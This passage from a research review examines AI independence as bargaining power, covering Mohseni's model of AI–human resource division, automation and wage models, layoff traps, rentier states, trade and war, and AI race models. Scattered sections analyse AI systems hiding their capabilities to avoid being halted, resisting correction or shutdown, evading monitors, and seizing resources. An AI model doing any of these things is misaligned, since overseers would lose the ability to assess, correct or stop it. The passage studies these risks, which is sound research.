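The experiments closest to the theory let people choose between human and machine partners. In *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), people and language-model bots competed to be chosen as partners. The bots were more trustworthy than the humans, but when nobody knew which was which, people did not choose the bots more often. They credited the human candidates with the bots' good behaviour. People came to prefer the bots only once they could learn how each type of partner behaved. A machine may therefore need a track record before people treat it as a fallback.

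*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) tested the effect of being labeled as AI. Its 2,234 participants bargained in groups of three over 12 points, and any two players could make a deal and leave out the third. All the players were human, but some were shown to the others as AI. In mixed groups, players labeled as AI earned £0.73 per round and the rest £0.88, a gap of about 18%. They joined slightly fewer deals (84% of rounds instead of 88%), but most of the gap came from getting less in the deals they did join. The gap was about as large when the instructions described the AI as acting for a human. A rival that negotiates through an AI could therefore get worse terms, although real AI agents might bargain better than the people in this experiment.

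Buyers seem to care less about whether they are dealing with a person or a machine. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) ran a market with 1,025 participants in which people designed computer games with the help of an AI coding agent, while an AI designed others without human input. In the first study, buyers would pay an average of $0.47 for a game the AI had designed alone and $0.37 for one a person had designed. Telling them who had designed the game made no difference. The AI also outperformed professionals from creative industries. The AI replaces human designers in this market, but buyers and designers have no ongoing relationship for it to disrupt.

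Atella-Suri and Kube cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski in which replacing a human team member with a machine lowered trust and effort in the team, even though the machine was better at the task than human workers. This effect would reduce the machine's value as a fallback.

None of these experiments gives people in an ongoing partnership a machine that raises their payoffs if they break up. Such a test could use the standard repeated prisoner's dilemma and raise P for one player, both or neither, with T, R and S held fixed. Experimenters should also ask players how much they think the machine is worth, because players may misjudge it. Amateur designers in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment expected their own games to sell for 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals expected 17 cents more. Both groups changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea for a game,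 before playing it.

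## Bargaining power when one side no longer needs the other

A party that no longer needs its partner may keep the partnership going, but it can insist on better terms. Mohseni asks how far the terms can shift between a population of AI systems and humanity, and whether people could end up worse off than before AI existed.

In the model, the two sides divide one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials. People get the share x and the AI gets the rest, 1 − x. The AI needs no feelings or wishes for this, only behaviour that consistently serves some goal. Four quantities matter most:

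- θ is the AI's independence, the fraction of its full output that it can produce without people.
- γ is the damage people can do to the AI if talks fail, as a fraction of its full output.
- α is the AI's care for people, the weight between 0 and 1 that it puts on their payoff instead of its own goal. Mohseni calls this alignment.
- x_h is the share of resources that would leave people as well off as they were before AI.

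### Why the fallback can be worse than the past

If a fleet of trawlers arrives in a bay that a village has always fished alone, the village can negotiate with the fleet over how to share the bay. But if the talks fail, the village does not get its old catch back, because the trawlers are still there. It may therefore have to accept a deal that leaves it worse off than before the fleet arrived, though it will still reject any deal that is worse than having no agreement.

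In the formula Mohseni uses for calculations, people's payoff from a share x is

1 − e^(−sx)

where s is the productivity of resources in human hands. Before AI, people had all the resources and s was 1, so their payoff was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. AI raises s. People reach their old payoff when s times x equals 1, so x_h = 1/s. If AI makes resources in human hands five times as productive, x_h is 0.2, which means that a fifth of the resources is now as good as all of them used to be.

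Suppose people would lose half their old payoff if talks broke down, leaving them with 0.32. At the higher productivity, a share of just under 8% would give them that much. They would therefore accept 10%, even though they need 20% to be as well off as before. People could lose this much without a war, for example if the AI outbid them for land and energy.

### How much exchange can protect

Start with an AI that does not care about people at all and gives them resources only in return for their help. Let κ be what it could produce with all the resources and full human help. If it gives people the share x, it produces κ(1 − x). Without them it produces κθ. Dealing with people therefore makes the AI better off only if

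κ(1 − x) > κθ, or x < 1 − θ

People are better off than before only if x is larger than x_h. A share that benefits both sides exists only if

1 − θ > x_h

An AI's capability, κ, cancels out of the fraction of the resources it would give up to keep people's help. An AI can become a thousand times as capable and still depend on people for the same fraction of its output, in which case it would give up the same fraction of the resources.

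If x_h is 0.2, exchange can protect people only while θ is below 0.8. When θ is 0.7, the AI would give at most 30% of the resources for people's help, so any share between 20% and 30% benefits both sides. When θ is 0.85, it would give at most 15%, so no share would benefit both.

This limit depends on the assumed minimum share that sustains human work, institutions and infrastructure. In the model, people help fully if they get at least this share and not at all if they get less. The limit of 0.8 holds if the minimum is 0.2 or lower. If the minimum were 0.3, 1 − θ would have to exceed 0.3, so exchange would stop protecting people at θ = 0.7.

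People have a second source of leverage if they can damage the AI when talks fail. The AI's fallback is then κ(θ − γ), so it prefers an agreement when people's share, x, is below 1 − θ + γ. The table shows how independent the AI can become before people can no longer get the share they need, assuming that share is enough to sustain their work.

| Productivity of resources in human hands | Share people need (x_h) | Limit on θ if γ = 0 | Limit on θ if γ = 0.1 |
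|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 5 times | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 20 times | 0.05 | 0.95 | None |

Between the two limits, the AI gives people resources partly to avoid being harmed. In the second row at a θ of 0.85, it would produce 0.85κ if people did not exist, 0.8κ if it gave them a fifth of the resources, and 0.75κ if talks failed. It does better with an agreement than without one, but it would do better still if there were no people, so Mohseni does not count the relationship as mutually beneficial. The leverage people get from being able to do harm also shrinks as the AI grows more capable. Damage of 100 units is a γ of 0.1 for an AI that can produce 1,000 units, but only 0.01 for one that can produce 10,000.

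Even below these limits, people may not get the share they need. In one example, θ is 0.5, the two sides have equal bargaining power, people cannot harm the AI, and resources are five times as productive. If people would lose half their old payoff in a breakdown, the Nash bargaining formula gives them about 24% of the resources, which is more than they need. If they would lose all of it, they get about 19%, slightly too little. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power, perhaps because it is more patient or acts faster, could push people down to their fallback payoff even if it depended on them completely.

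Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters. A share that would benefit both sides existed in 62% of them, but people ended up better off in only 37% if the AI did not care about them. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose, so they are not probabilities. Competition among several AI systems for human help would raise people's share, but never above 1 − θ, because at that point the winning AI gains nothing by winning.

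### Comparative advantage and wages

A common reply is that people will always have something to sell. The economics writer Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, bases this on comparative advantage, the principle that each party should do the work for which it gives up the least. Suppose a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in an hour-long medical appointment, while a human doctor can produce $200. If the same computing power could produce $2,000 in electrical engineering, using it for medicine would waste $1,000, so the human should see the patient despite being the worse doctor.

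The argument requires a limit on AI that does not also limit people. Computing power could be such a limit, since people do not run on chips, but people and AI both need energy and land. Smith accepts that if more energy were all it took to make more computing power, it could make economic sense to starve people to run more AI. He thinks governments would probably prevent this. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he presented it as a case for limiting how much land and energy data centres can use.

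In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models what happens to wages when AI can do all work and computing power keeps growing. The economy cannot keep growing without more of certain "bottleneck" work, which likely includes food and energy production. Because the supply of human labour is fixed in the model, bottleneck work left entirely to people would eventually hold back the rest of the economy, so AI takes on all of it. This is consistent with comparative advantage, because when a huge country trades with a tiny one, the huge one may produce both goods, and its own costs then set their prices.

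People can still work alongside the AI, but an hour of their work is worth only the computing power it saves. Suppose it takes 2 units of computing power to replace an hour of human work, and each unit earns $10. The hourly wage is then $20. If people work 50 hours and there are 100 units of computing power, each earns $1,000, so people receive 50% of total income. If computing power grows to 10,000 units and each unit still earns $10, people still earn $1,000, but total income rises to $101,000 and their share falls to about 1%.

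Restrepo also shows that total wages would be no lower than in an economy without AI. If they were lower, a group of workers could produce more by leaving and working together without AI. This argument fails if production also needs something scarce, such as land, because the group would have to compete with the AI economy for it. Restrepo expects this problem to be limited, since AI should also help expand the supply of land and energy.

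Wages fall much more sharply in Korinek and Suh's (2024) model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do everything people can.) Automation raises wages by making the economy more productive, but lowers them by crowding people into fewer tasks. In one example, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, and soon afterwards fall by about 85%. In a simulation where machines become able to do every task within 20 years, wages collapse before the 20 years are over, while output growth eventually reaches 18% a year.

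The two results are compatible because they measure wages against different baselines. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, the wage after full automation is the same as it would have been with no automation, so the collapse only removes what partial automation had added. Restrepo compares wages under full automation with wages in an economy without computing power, which leaves out that earlier rise. For people living through the change, the fall from the peak may matter more than the comparison with an economy without computing power.

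Korinek and Suh find that wages could also rise forever if enough tasks always remain too complex for machines and investment keeps up with automation. However, a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, would eventually end wage growth even if machines could never do some tasks. In their example, wages peak after about 10 years.

Comparative advantage is a poor guide to how well people would live. The forum post *Why I'm worried about job loss* points out that it does not determine wages, the number of jobs or who gets the gains. Another post, *On comparative advantage and AGI*, adds that the market wage for much human work could be too low to live on. Smith himself discusses horses, which still had a comparative advantage in pulling things after motor vehicles arrived. Their numbers fell anyway, because the city land and human care they needed had become more valuable for other uses.

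In Mohseni's terms, comparative advantage shows that θ is below 1. But for trade to leave people as well off as before, the gain from their help (1 − θ) must be larger than the share of resources they need (x_h). If human help adds only 5% to what the AI can produce and people need 20% of the resources, trade will leave them worse off than before.

### Suppliers who can undercut each other

People may not receive the full value of their help, even when an AI depends on it, if the AI can get the same help from someone else. Suppose an AI needs electricity to run and would pay up to 10 for it. Either of two identical power companies could supply it, and each would get 2 without the contract. If one asks for 6, the other can win the contract by asking for 5. They keep undercutting each other until the price falls to 2, which leaves the winner no better off than it would have been without the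 contract.

Mohseni proves this for two or more identical suppliers. A supplier gets leverage from controlling a chokepoint, an input that the AI cannot get elsewhere. If the two power companies bargained together, they could ask for much more than 2, but each would be tempted to undercut the other. Workers are in a similar position when many people can do the same job, which is one reason they form unions.

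### Stopping a change that could benefit both

A party that expects to become weaker may try to stop the change while it still can. Suppose two parties produce 10 units together and neither can produce anything alone, so they get 5 each. A new system would let them produce 30 together, but one of them could then produce 28 alone. Cooperation would add only 2, and if they split this equally, the weaker party would get 1. It would therefore block the system to keep its 5, although a division of 20 and 10 would make both better off than they are now.

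The stronger party could promise the 10 in advance, but once it had the system it would have no reason to keep the promise. A binding promise would solve this problem, but Mohseni notes that it would have to bind an AI that might later outwit whoever enforces it, and that people should negotiate it while they still have leverage. Without such a promise, a state in the weaker party's position might attack a rising rival early.

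Mohseni's version has two periods, and people can halt the transition to more independent AI after the first. In a numerical example, they halted it wastefully in 65% of the cases considered when the AI did not care about them at all. When α, which measures how much the AI cares about people, was 0.8, the share rose to 86%, because the more caring AI had given people a better deal in the first period, so they had more to lose. Wasteful halts disappeared only once α passed about 0.995.

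A plan to halt AI once it becomes too capable gives the AI a reason to hide how capable it is. In Mohseni's model, if hiding takes little effort and often goes undetected, every highly capable AI does it, including those that care about people. Catching an AI hiding its capabilities would therefore not show that it had bad intentions.

### How much the stronger side must care

When θ is 1 and people can do no damage, an AI that does not care about them loses output on everything it leaves them. One that does care weighs this loss against their gain. Keeping one more unit of resources is worth κ to its own goal. Giving that unit to people who are exactly as well off as before AI is worth s/e to them, where e is about 2.72. If the AI has all the bargaining power, it will leave people better off than before only if

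α × s/e > (1 − α) × κ

With s at 5, the AI needs an α above 0.84 if κ is 10, above 0.98 if κ is 100 and above 0.998 if κ is 1,000. These thresholds depend on the units used to measure the two payoffs, so only the trend towards 1 means much. That trend depends on the AI having an insatiable goal, meaning that extra resources become ever more valuable to it as its capability grows. When Mohseni instead assumed that their value did not grow with capability, no case required an α of 0.9 or more.

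The objection that economic growth will make people easy to support is partly right, because the required care stops rising if s rises as fast as κ. When s and κ are equal, an α of about 0.73 is always enough. But people still need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce those needs only so far. Growth also doesn't give an AI with no care for people a reason to leave them anything.

Another objection, which Mohseni attributes to Barnett, is that an AI that no longer needs people has less reason to harm them. If it can get everything it wants without taking anything people have, people can keep living as they did before. Mohseni agrees. On this view, complete independence ends the mutual benefit but does not by itself make people worse off than they were before AI. The danger comes from an AI that wants the same resources people do.

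People may also want to be able to correct the AI, and more resources may not make up for losing that power. An AI that wants only a limited amount of resources could still resist correction, because correction might change its goal. The more often people would use their power to correct the AI, the more the AI would have to care about them to accept their having that power.

AI systems' care for people might also fail to last if systems that keep more for themselves spread faster. Suppose caring systems leave people 20% of their resources and selfish ones leave nothing. If monitors catch half of the selfish systems and take half of what each one has, the average penalty is 25%, which is more than the 20% caring systems give up, so the selfish systems die out. If monitors catch only 30%, the average penalty falls to 15% and selfish systems take over. When the monitors are themselves AI systems,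 selfish systems can also take over once enough of the monitors are selfish.

### Contracts, property and courts

Even if AI does not care about people, legal rights might protect them. Mohseni cites the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that a law all parties accept matters more than shared values, and that people could live on income from what they own. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving AI systems legal rights too, including the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm.

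If an AI's goals differ from its owner's, and the owner can legally shut it down or retrain it, the AI has a reason to resist. That gives people a reason to attack first. In one example, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. A side that attacks alone gets 5,000 and leaves the other with nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a contract not to attack would not solve it, because there might be no court left to enforce it after an attack.

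Courts could enforce small trades, though, such as computing time in exchange for a new vaccine. If each trade gives both sides 3, they will have earned more than 5,000 each after 1,667 trades. An attack would end the trading, so the choice becomes:

| | AI attacks | AI keeps trading |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **People keep trading** | 0, 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

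This is a stag hunt. With trades worth 6,000 in total, a side would do better to trade only if it was more than 50% sure the other would not attack.

In Salib and Goldstein's example, discounting future trades can make peace the worse choice however many trades are possible. They leave discounting out and say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. But with a discount factor of δ per trade, endless trading is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If δ is 0.99, it is worth 300, and no number of trades would make peace the better choice. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that trade has to be very valuable compared with what an attack could seize if it is to favor peace.

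Some evidence suggests that trade makes conflict less likely. In one randomised trial, Israelis who were given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. But in such studies both sides are human, and neither can do all of the other's work.

Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not protect people who had nothing left to offer. Like Smith, they rely on comparative advantage and treat energy as the main danger. Suppose an AI wants to find as many prime numbers as possible. If it is short of chips, it may pay people to maintain its servers, because chips used to control robots can't be used to find primes. If it is short of energy, it would do better to seize the power supply than to use energy keeping people alive. They say their argument may not apply to AI systems strong enough to overpower humanity reliably.

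In Mohseni's model, courts and property rights can protect people by raising γ, the penalty the AI faces for breaking the rules. They work as long as 1 − θ + γ is larger than x_h. If people can no longer impose that penalty themselves, someone else has to enforce the law. If the enforcer is another AI, people's protection depends on whether it cares about them. Hanson's retirees would need a court that could still make the AI pay their income.

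### When people control the AI

If AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, the people who control it are the stronger party. In the model, α then measures how much they care about everyone else, and θ is the fraction of their full output that they could produce with their machines alone.

Suppose the owners of AI could produce 85% of their output without anyone else's work, and everyone else needs 20% of the total to be as well off as before. The owners would give at most 15% for that work, which is less than the others need. If the others could also do damage worth 10% of output, for instance by blocking ports, the owners would give as much as 25%. An ordinary strike would not raise this limit, because the 15% already accounts for the work that strikers withhold. Everyone else could also use taxation as leverage, unless they lose their political influence along with their jobs.

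Some proposals aim to preserve human leverage over AI by controlling the supply of chips and data centres. Mohseni points out that this leverage would belong to whoever controls the chokepoint, and everyone else would depend on how that group treated them. In a numerical example with an AI that has its own goals, 5% of people control what it depends on. This group stays better off than before, even if the AI doesn't care about them at all, until θ passes 0.92. When θ is only 0.5, everyone else already needs the AI's care for them, α, to be 0.81 to stay better off.

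Much of that gap comes from other assumptions. Mohseni gave the majority less bargaining power than the elite and assumed they would lose four times as large a fraction of their old payoff if talks broke down. When both groups had equal bargaining power and lost the same fraction, the majority also needed no care from the AI at a θ of 0.5.

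## Workers, citizens and trading partners who can be replaced

A company that replaces workers with AI saves their wages. But those workers were also customers, and much of their lost spending would have gone to the company's competitors. Governments depend on the same people for taxes and soldiers, and countries depend on each other for goods, but AI could weaken all of these ties.

### Why competing firms automate too much

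*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry whose firms all foresee that layoffs will reduce spending on their products, and automate anyway. As a simple example, suppose four firms share the industry's sales equally, and each can save $60 by replacing a worker. The worker's lost income takes $80 of spending away from the industry, of which $20 would have gone to the employer. Replacing the worker therefore earns a firm $40, whatever its rivals do. But the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, because if all four replace a worker, each saves $60 and loses $80. A monopolist would bear the whole $80 loss, so it would keep the worker.

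In the full model, some jobs are harder to automate than others, so firms may stop partway. It has four main quantities:

- s is what a firm saves in wages per automated job, after paying for the AI.
- ℓ is the spending the industry loses per automated job.
- N is the number of firms.
- k is the cost of fitting AI into the hardest job. This cost rises steadily from zero for the easiest job.

A firm automates until the next job would cost more to convert than the firm would gain. Since it bears only 1/N of the lost spending, it automates this share of its jobs:

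(s − ℓ/N)/k

The firms' joint profit would be highest if each counted the whole loss and automated only

(s − ℓ)/k

Suppose a worker costs $100 and AI can do the same job for $30, so the saving per job, s, is $70. Each displaced worker loses 70% of their income and would have spent half of that on the industry's products, so the lost spending per job, ℓ, is $35. With seven firms and a k of 100, each firm automates 65% of its jobs, although they would all do best if each automated 35%.

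| | No automation | Best for the firms jointly (35%) | What competing firms choose (65%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in profit per original job | 0 | +$6.13 | +$1.63 |
| Workers' income compared with no automation | 100% | 75.5% | 54.5% |

Firms in this example still gain from AI, but they lose most of the gain because they automate too many jobs. The excess grows with the number of competitors. Two firms would automate 52.5% of jobs, and a very large number of firms would automate almost 70%.

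Better AI widens the gap. If a machine produces more than the person it replaces, each firm hopes to take sales from its rivals by automating faster, but when all of them do so, their market shares stay the same. Better AI does not necessarily make society poorer overall, because customers get more for their money. Lower wages reduce the incentive to automate, but firms stop automating too much only if wages fall close to the cost of AI, and by then workers have little to spend.

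### Bargaining, profit-sharing and a tax

Workers could demand severance pay, which would make automation less attractive. At $20 per job, firms in the example would automate 46% of jobs. The share that maximises their joint profit would also fall, to 25%, so the gap would shrink from 30 percentage points to 21. Some of the gap would remain because most of the lost spending hurts the owners of rival firms, who take no part in talks between a firm and its workers.

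An agreement would have to include all seven firms. If only four joined, they would automate 50% of jobs and the other three would still automate 65%. If all seven agreed to automate 35%, any one could earn another $4.50 per job by going back to 65%.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that voluntary agreements cannot work, but their model has only one period. If the firms faced the same choice repeatedly, the formula for repeated games implies that agreements could hold if δ, the weight firms put on the next round, were at least 0.5. Many firms could meet that threshold. Detecting cheating would be a bigger obstacle, because firms cannot easily see how much of a rival's work machines do. If they took four rounds to notice cheating, the threshold would rise to 0.84.

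Most other remedies barely affect the decision to automate. If firms had to give workers half their profits, they would still automate 64% of jobs. A basic income raises everyone's spending whether or not a particular firm automates. A tax on profits takes the same percentage at every level of automation, so the most profitable level does not change.

The remedy that works in the model is a tax on each automated job, equal to the loss it causes other firms:

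ℓ × (1 − 1/N)

In the example, the right tax is $30. Firms would then automate 35% of jobs, and the government could spend the revenue on retraining. As displaced workers recovered more of their income, the right tax would fall, reaching zero if they recovered all of it. If they moved into better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little and the government should subsidise automation. The tax would require reliable records of what each firm has automated, and one country acting alone might drive the work abroad. In the June 2026 version, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that once hardly any human work remains, the tax has nothing left to correct and a basic income funded from profits becomes the main remedy.

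However, other spending can replace the lost spending. Owners who earn more from automation also save more, which should lower interest rates until other people borrow and spend the money. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that the tax would then be unnecessary, but they think it is justified when interest rates are already near zero or displaced workers cannot borrow against future earnings.

No direct evidence supports the model yet. US employers announced more than a million job cuts in 2025 but cited AI for only about 55,000. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect the effect to show up as falling profits in industries with many layoffs, but say layoffs have so far been too small and slow to test this.

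### When firms would keep their workers if others did

Human workers may also make a firm's product better. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) models local service firms, such as law offices and design studios, that all use AI but can choose whether to keep a full human team. A firm with a full team keeps more of each dollar of sales but has to pay the team even when business is slow, while an automated firm pays for AI only when it has orders.

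Suppose a firm with a team keeps 80 cents of each dollar after AI fees and pays 60 in wages. An automated firm keeps 30 cents and pays 10 in wages. Workers spend most of their wages locally, while AI fees go to a supplier elsewhere, so each firm sells 120 if the others keep their teams and 80 if they automate. These invented numbers give the following profits:

| | Others keep their teams | Others automate |
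|---|---|---|
| **Firm keeps its team** | 36 | 4 |
| **Firm automates** | 26 | 14 |

This is a stag hunt in which every firm does best if they all keep their teams. If the firms have already automated, a temporary payment from automated firms to firms with teams could bring the teams back. The payment could then end, because no firm would want to automate alone.

Better AI could remove this possibility. If an automated firm kept 40 cents of each dollar instead of 30, it would earn 38 when the others kept their teams, more than the 36 it would earn by keeping its own. All firms would then automate and earn 22 each, as in the prisoner's dilemma of *The AI Layoff Trap*. Which model fits an industry therefore depends on how much human teams still add to the value of its products.

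Journalists, researchers and artists might keep their leverage because AI companies need new information from them. But information is so easy to copy that its price tends towards zero. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that information producers bargain as a group, which may require changes to antitrust rules.

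### Rulers who need fewer people

Governments have needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this need is part of why states built schools and extended political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers and soldiers, who can refuse orders.

AI could weaken each of these constraints. A government could live on taxes from AI companies, use machines as soldiers and officials, and detect protests before they grow. This could happen without anyone planning it, because each government has a reason to adopt AI when rival states are adopting it. Elections might continue but have less and less influence over what governments do. Paying people a basic income from AI profits could even make the problem worse, since they would depend more on a state that needed them less.

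Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare this future with states that get their income from oil or minerals. Such a state can collect money without a productive population, so it gains less from educating people. They expect governments and companies that get their income from AI to have the same weak incentive to invest in people. Competition between states could add to the problem, because a country that taxed its AI companies to support its citizens might fall behind one that did not.

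But resource-rich states have treated their people very differently. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, both of which earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. From 1971 to 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that credible threats of revolt led rulers such as Oman's to share the money. Norway was already a stable democracy with little corruption when it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen.

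Drago and Laine reply that Oman's route would no longer be available if AI made revolts hopeless. Norway's route requires good institutions before the money arrives, which many rich democracies have. But Norway gets about 70% of its state revenue from sources other than oil, and people staff its army and civil service. Norway shows that a democracy can handle a large windfall, but it has never had to manage without its citizens' work.

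Another way to test the argument is to ask how many supporters a ruler needs. *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (2024) restates the theory of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which a ruler stays in power by keeping a winning coalition of W supporters happy, and a challenger tries to win over at least one of them with a better offer. Both can promise public goods, which benefit everyone, or private rewards for supporters only.

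Suppose a ruler can keep supporters loyal by spending 60 either on schools worth 2 to each resident or on gifts split equally among supporters. With 10 supporters, each gift is worth 6, so supporters prefer gifts. With 60 supporters, each gift is worth only 1, so they prefer schools. The ruler switches from schools to gifts when the number of supporters falls below 30.

The theory's budget limit allows for both of AI's possible effects:

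R + N × r × φ(g) ≥ p × g + W × z

On the right, the ruler buys an amount g of public goods at price p and gives each supporter a private reward z. On the left, R can be read as income that does not depend on the population, such as oil money. The other term is then tax revenue from N residents at rate r, where φ(g) measures how productive public goods make them. AI could raise R and make taxes less important, so the ruler would lose less revenue by neglecting schools. It could also reduce W by replacing soldiers and officials. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists loyal automated armies and bureaucracies among the ways power could become concentrated.

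In a democracy, however, voting rules determine much of W. A party that needs half the votes to govern still needs them even if AI companies pay all the taxes. The comparison with oil states therefore misses that people can have political power without being productive. That power protects them only while a government that loses an election has to leave office. Kulveit and colleagues worry that a government with automated security forces would find it easier to take away voters' rights. No state yet gets most of its revenue from AI or relies on an automated army, so the evidence comes from oil states, whose rulers still need human soldiers.

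### Countries that need less trade

According to the theory of commercial liberalism, trade discourages war because war would put the trade at risk. Companies with foreign suppliers also lobby their governments to avoid conflict. Structural realists expect trade to make war more likely, because countries that depend on each other have more leverage to use and more to quarrel about, including who gains most from trade and who takes whose technology. *The 2020s Political Economy of Machine Translation* (2020) applies both theories to AI translation, which could also calm or inflame conflicts.

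Historical evidence on whether trade reduces conflict is mixed. *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* (2014) describes a study by Barbieri covering 1870 to 1938, which found that low to moderate trade dependence went with fewer military conflicts but high dependence could go with more. Oneal and Russett found that trade reduces conflict after accounting for the distance between countries. These are correlations, and peaceful countries may simply trade more.

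The same review also reports that two countries are more likely to go to war if one of them trades more with the rest of the world but not with the other, because it can then do without that partner. A factory run by AI at home might have a similar effect, but it would not give the country more reasons for peace elsewhere, as new trading partners do.

The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that expected future trade matters more than current trade. Suppose a country gains 10 a year from trade and values each year's gain at 90% of the previous year's. If it expects the trade to last, the trade is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100, so it would not start a war that would win it 60 but end the trade. If it comes to expect a 10% chance each year that its partner will stop trading for good, the trade is worth only 10/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 53, and war looks better even though trade has not yet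 fallen.

If AI let the country produce for itself most of what it now imports, trade might be worth only 2 a year, or 20 in total. The war worth 60 would then be the better choice even if the country fully trusted its partner. But AI might also make conquest less valuable. If the war were fought over a mining region and new technology cut the region's value to 15, peace would again be better. A self-sufficient country would also have less reason to fear an embargo. The effect of AI therefore depends on whether it reduces the value of trade faster than the value of conquest.

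Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, describe a scenario in which automated mines, farms and factories make countries self-sufficient, and governments come to see their foreign relationships as expendable. Trade is no longer useful in diplomacy, and each side's preparations for war alarm the others. Critch and Tsimerman do not estimate how likely this is. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also consider a hopeful case, in which rapid growth largely ends scarcity as a cause of conflict, but warn that uneven growth could shift power quickly and make war more likely.

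Less trade can sometimes be safer. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (Liu and Wen, 2021) models how trade can shift power from one country to another, which tempts the declining country to start a trade war early. Some trade barriers can preserve cooperation by making such a war less rewarding, but they would do little about a rival whose growth came from AI at home.

It is also uncertain whether AI will reduce trade at all. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) predicts that AI will remove some obstacles to trade, and notes that the industries with the most AI innovation are also among the most closely tied to global supply chains. It adds that AI still has a very limited place in trade theory. The historical studies compare countries that traded more or less for other reasons, so they cannot show what happens when machines replace imports.

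### New dependence on chips and energy

A country that uses AI to replace imported goods may need to import the AI's hardware. *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (Toledo and Montes-Rojas, 2026) notes that the essential supply chains run through Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan. In the paper's simulations, the damage from political barriers to investment grows faster than the barriers themselves. Countries that are behind in AI lose most, because they need foreign capital and technology to catch up. Countries that can do business with both sides gain while the division is moderate, but lose this advantage as it becomes complete.

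AI could therefore make dependence more one-sided. A country with its own chips and models might stop needing a neighbour's manufactured goods while the neighbour still needed its technology. As in the bargaining model, the country with the better fallback could then demand better terms. The neighbour's dependence might discourage it from starting a conflict, but the stronger country would have less to lose from one.

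A chip embargo also takes effect more slowly than an interruption in fuel supplies. Toledo and Montes-Rojas put the depreciation of AI hardware at about 40% a year. At that rate, a country that could buy no more chips would have hardware worth about 22% of its original value after three years, although old chips might stay useful for longer than this suggests. A country whose data centres ran on imported gas could lose computing power as soon as its gas reserves ran out. Cheap solar power, which Critch and Tsimerman assume in their scenario, would reduce its dependence on imported gas but not on imported chips.

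## Why rivals race, and how fast

If AI gives its owner a better fallback than everyone else has, companies and states have a reason to build it first. Hurrying may make the AI more dangerous, and an accident could harm the winner, the losers and everyone outside the race. Economists use models to work out how much of this danger rivals would accept. In these models, racing means each rival chooses its own speed or precautions for its own benefit, taking the others' choices as given.

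### Trading safety for speed

Several later models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be any value between 0 and a maximum, M. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

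A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − E, where E is enmity. When E is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when E is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All of them choose the same safety level, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/M. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − E), so the difference is sE. But the cut also makes disaster 0.01 more likely whenever this team wins. Teams stop cutting where the gain equals the loss:

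sE/M = 1/n, or s = M/(En)

If the formula gives more than 1, teams take every precaution. With two teams, an M of 1 and an enmity (E) of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Reducing enmity to 0.5 removes the danger. With five teams at full enmity, the chance of disaster is 80%.

M measures how much capability matters compared with dropping precautions. A team that drops all its precautions adds 1 to its score, which is enough to decide most races if capabilities range from 0 to 1, but few if they range from 0 to 10.

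### What rivals know about each other

In this model, teams that know more often take greater risks. With M at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

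When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take fewer precautions. In the first row, a team with a capability of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.25, while a team with the maximum of 2 takes every precaution. A weak team's carelessness does harm only if that team wins, which requires all its rivals to be weak too.

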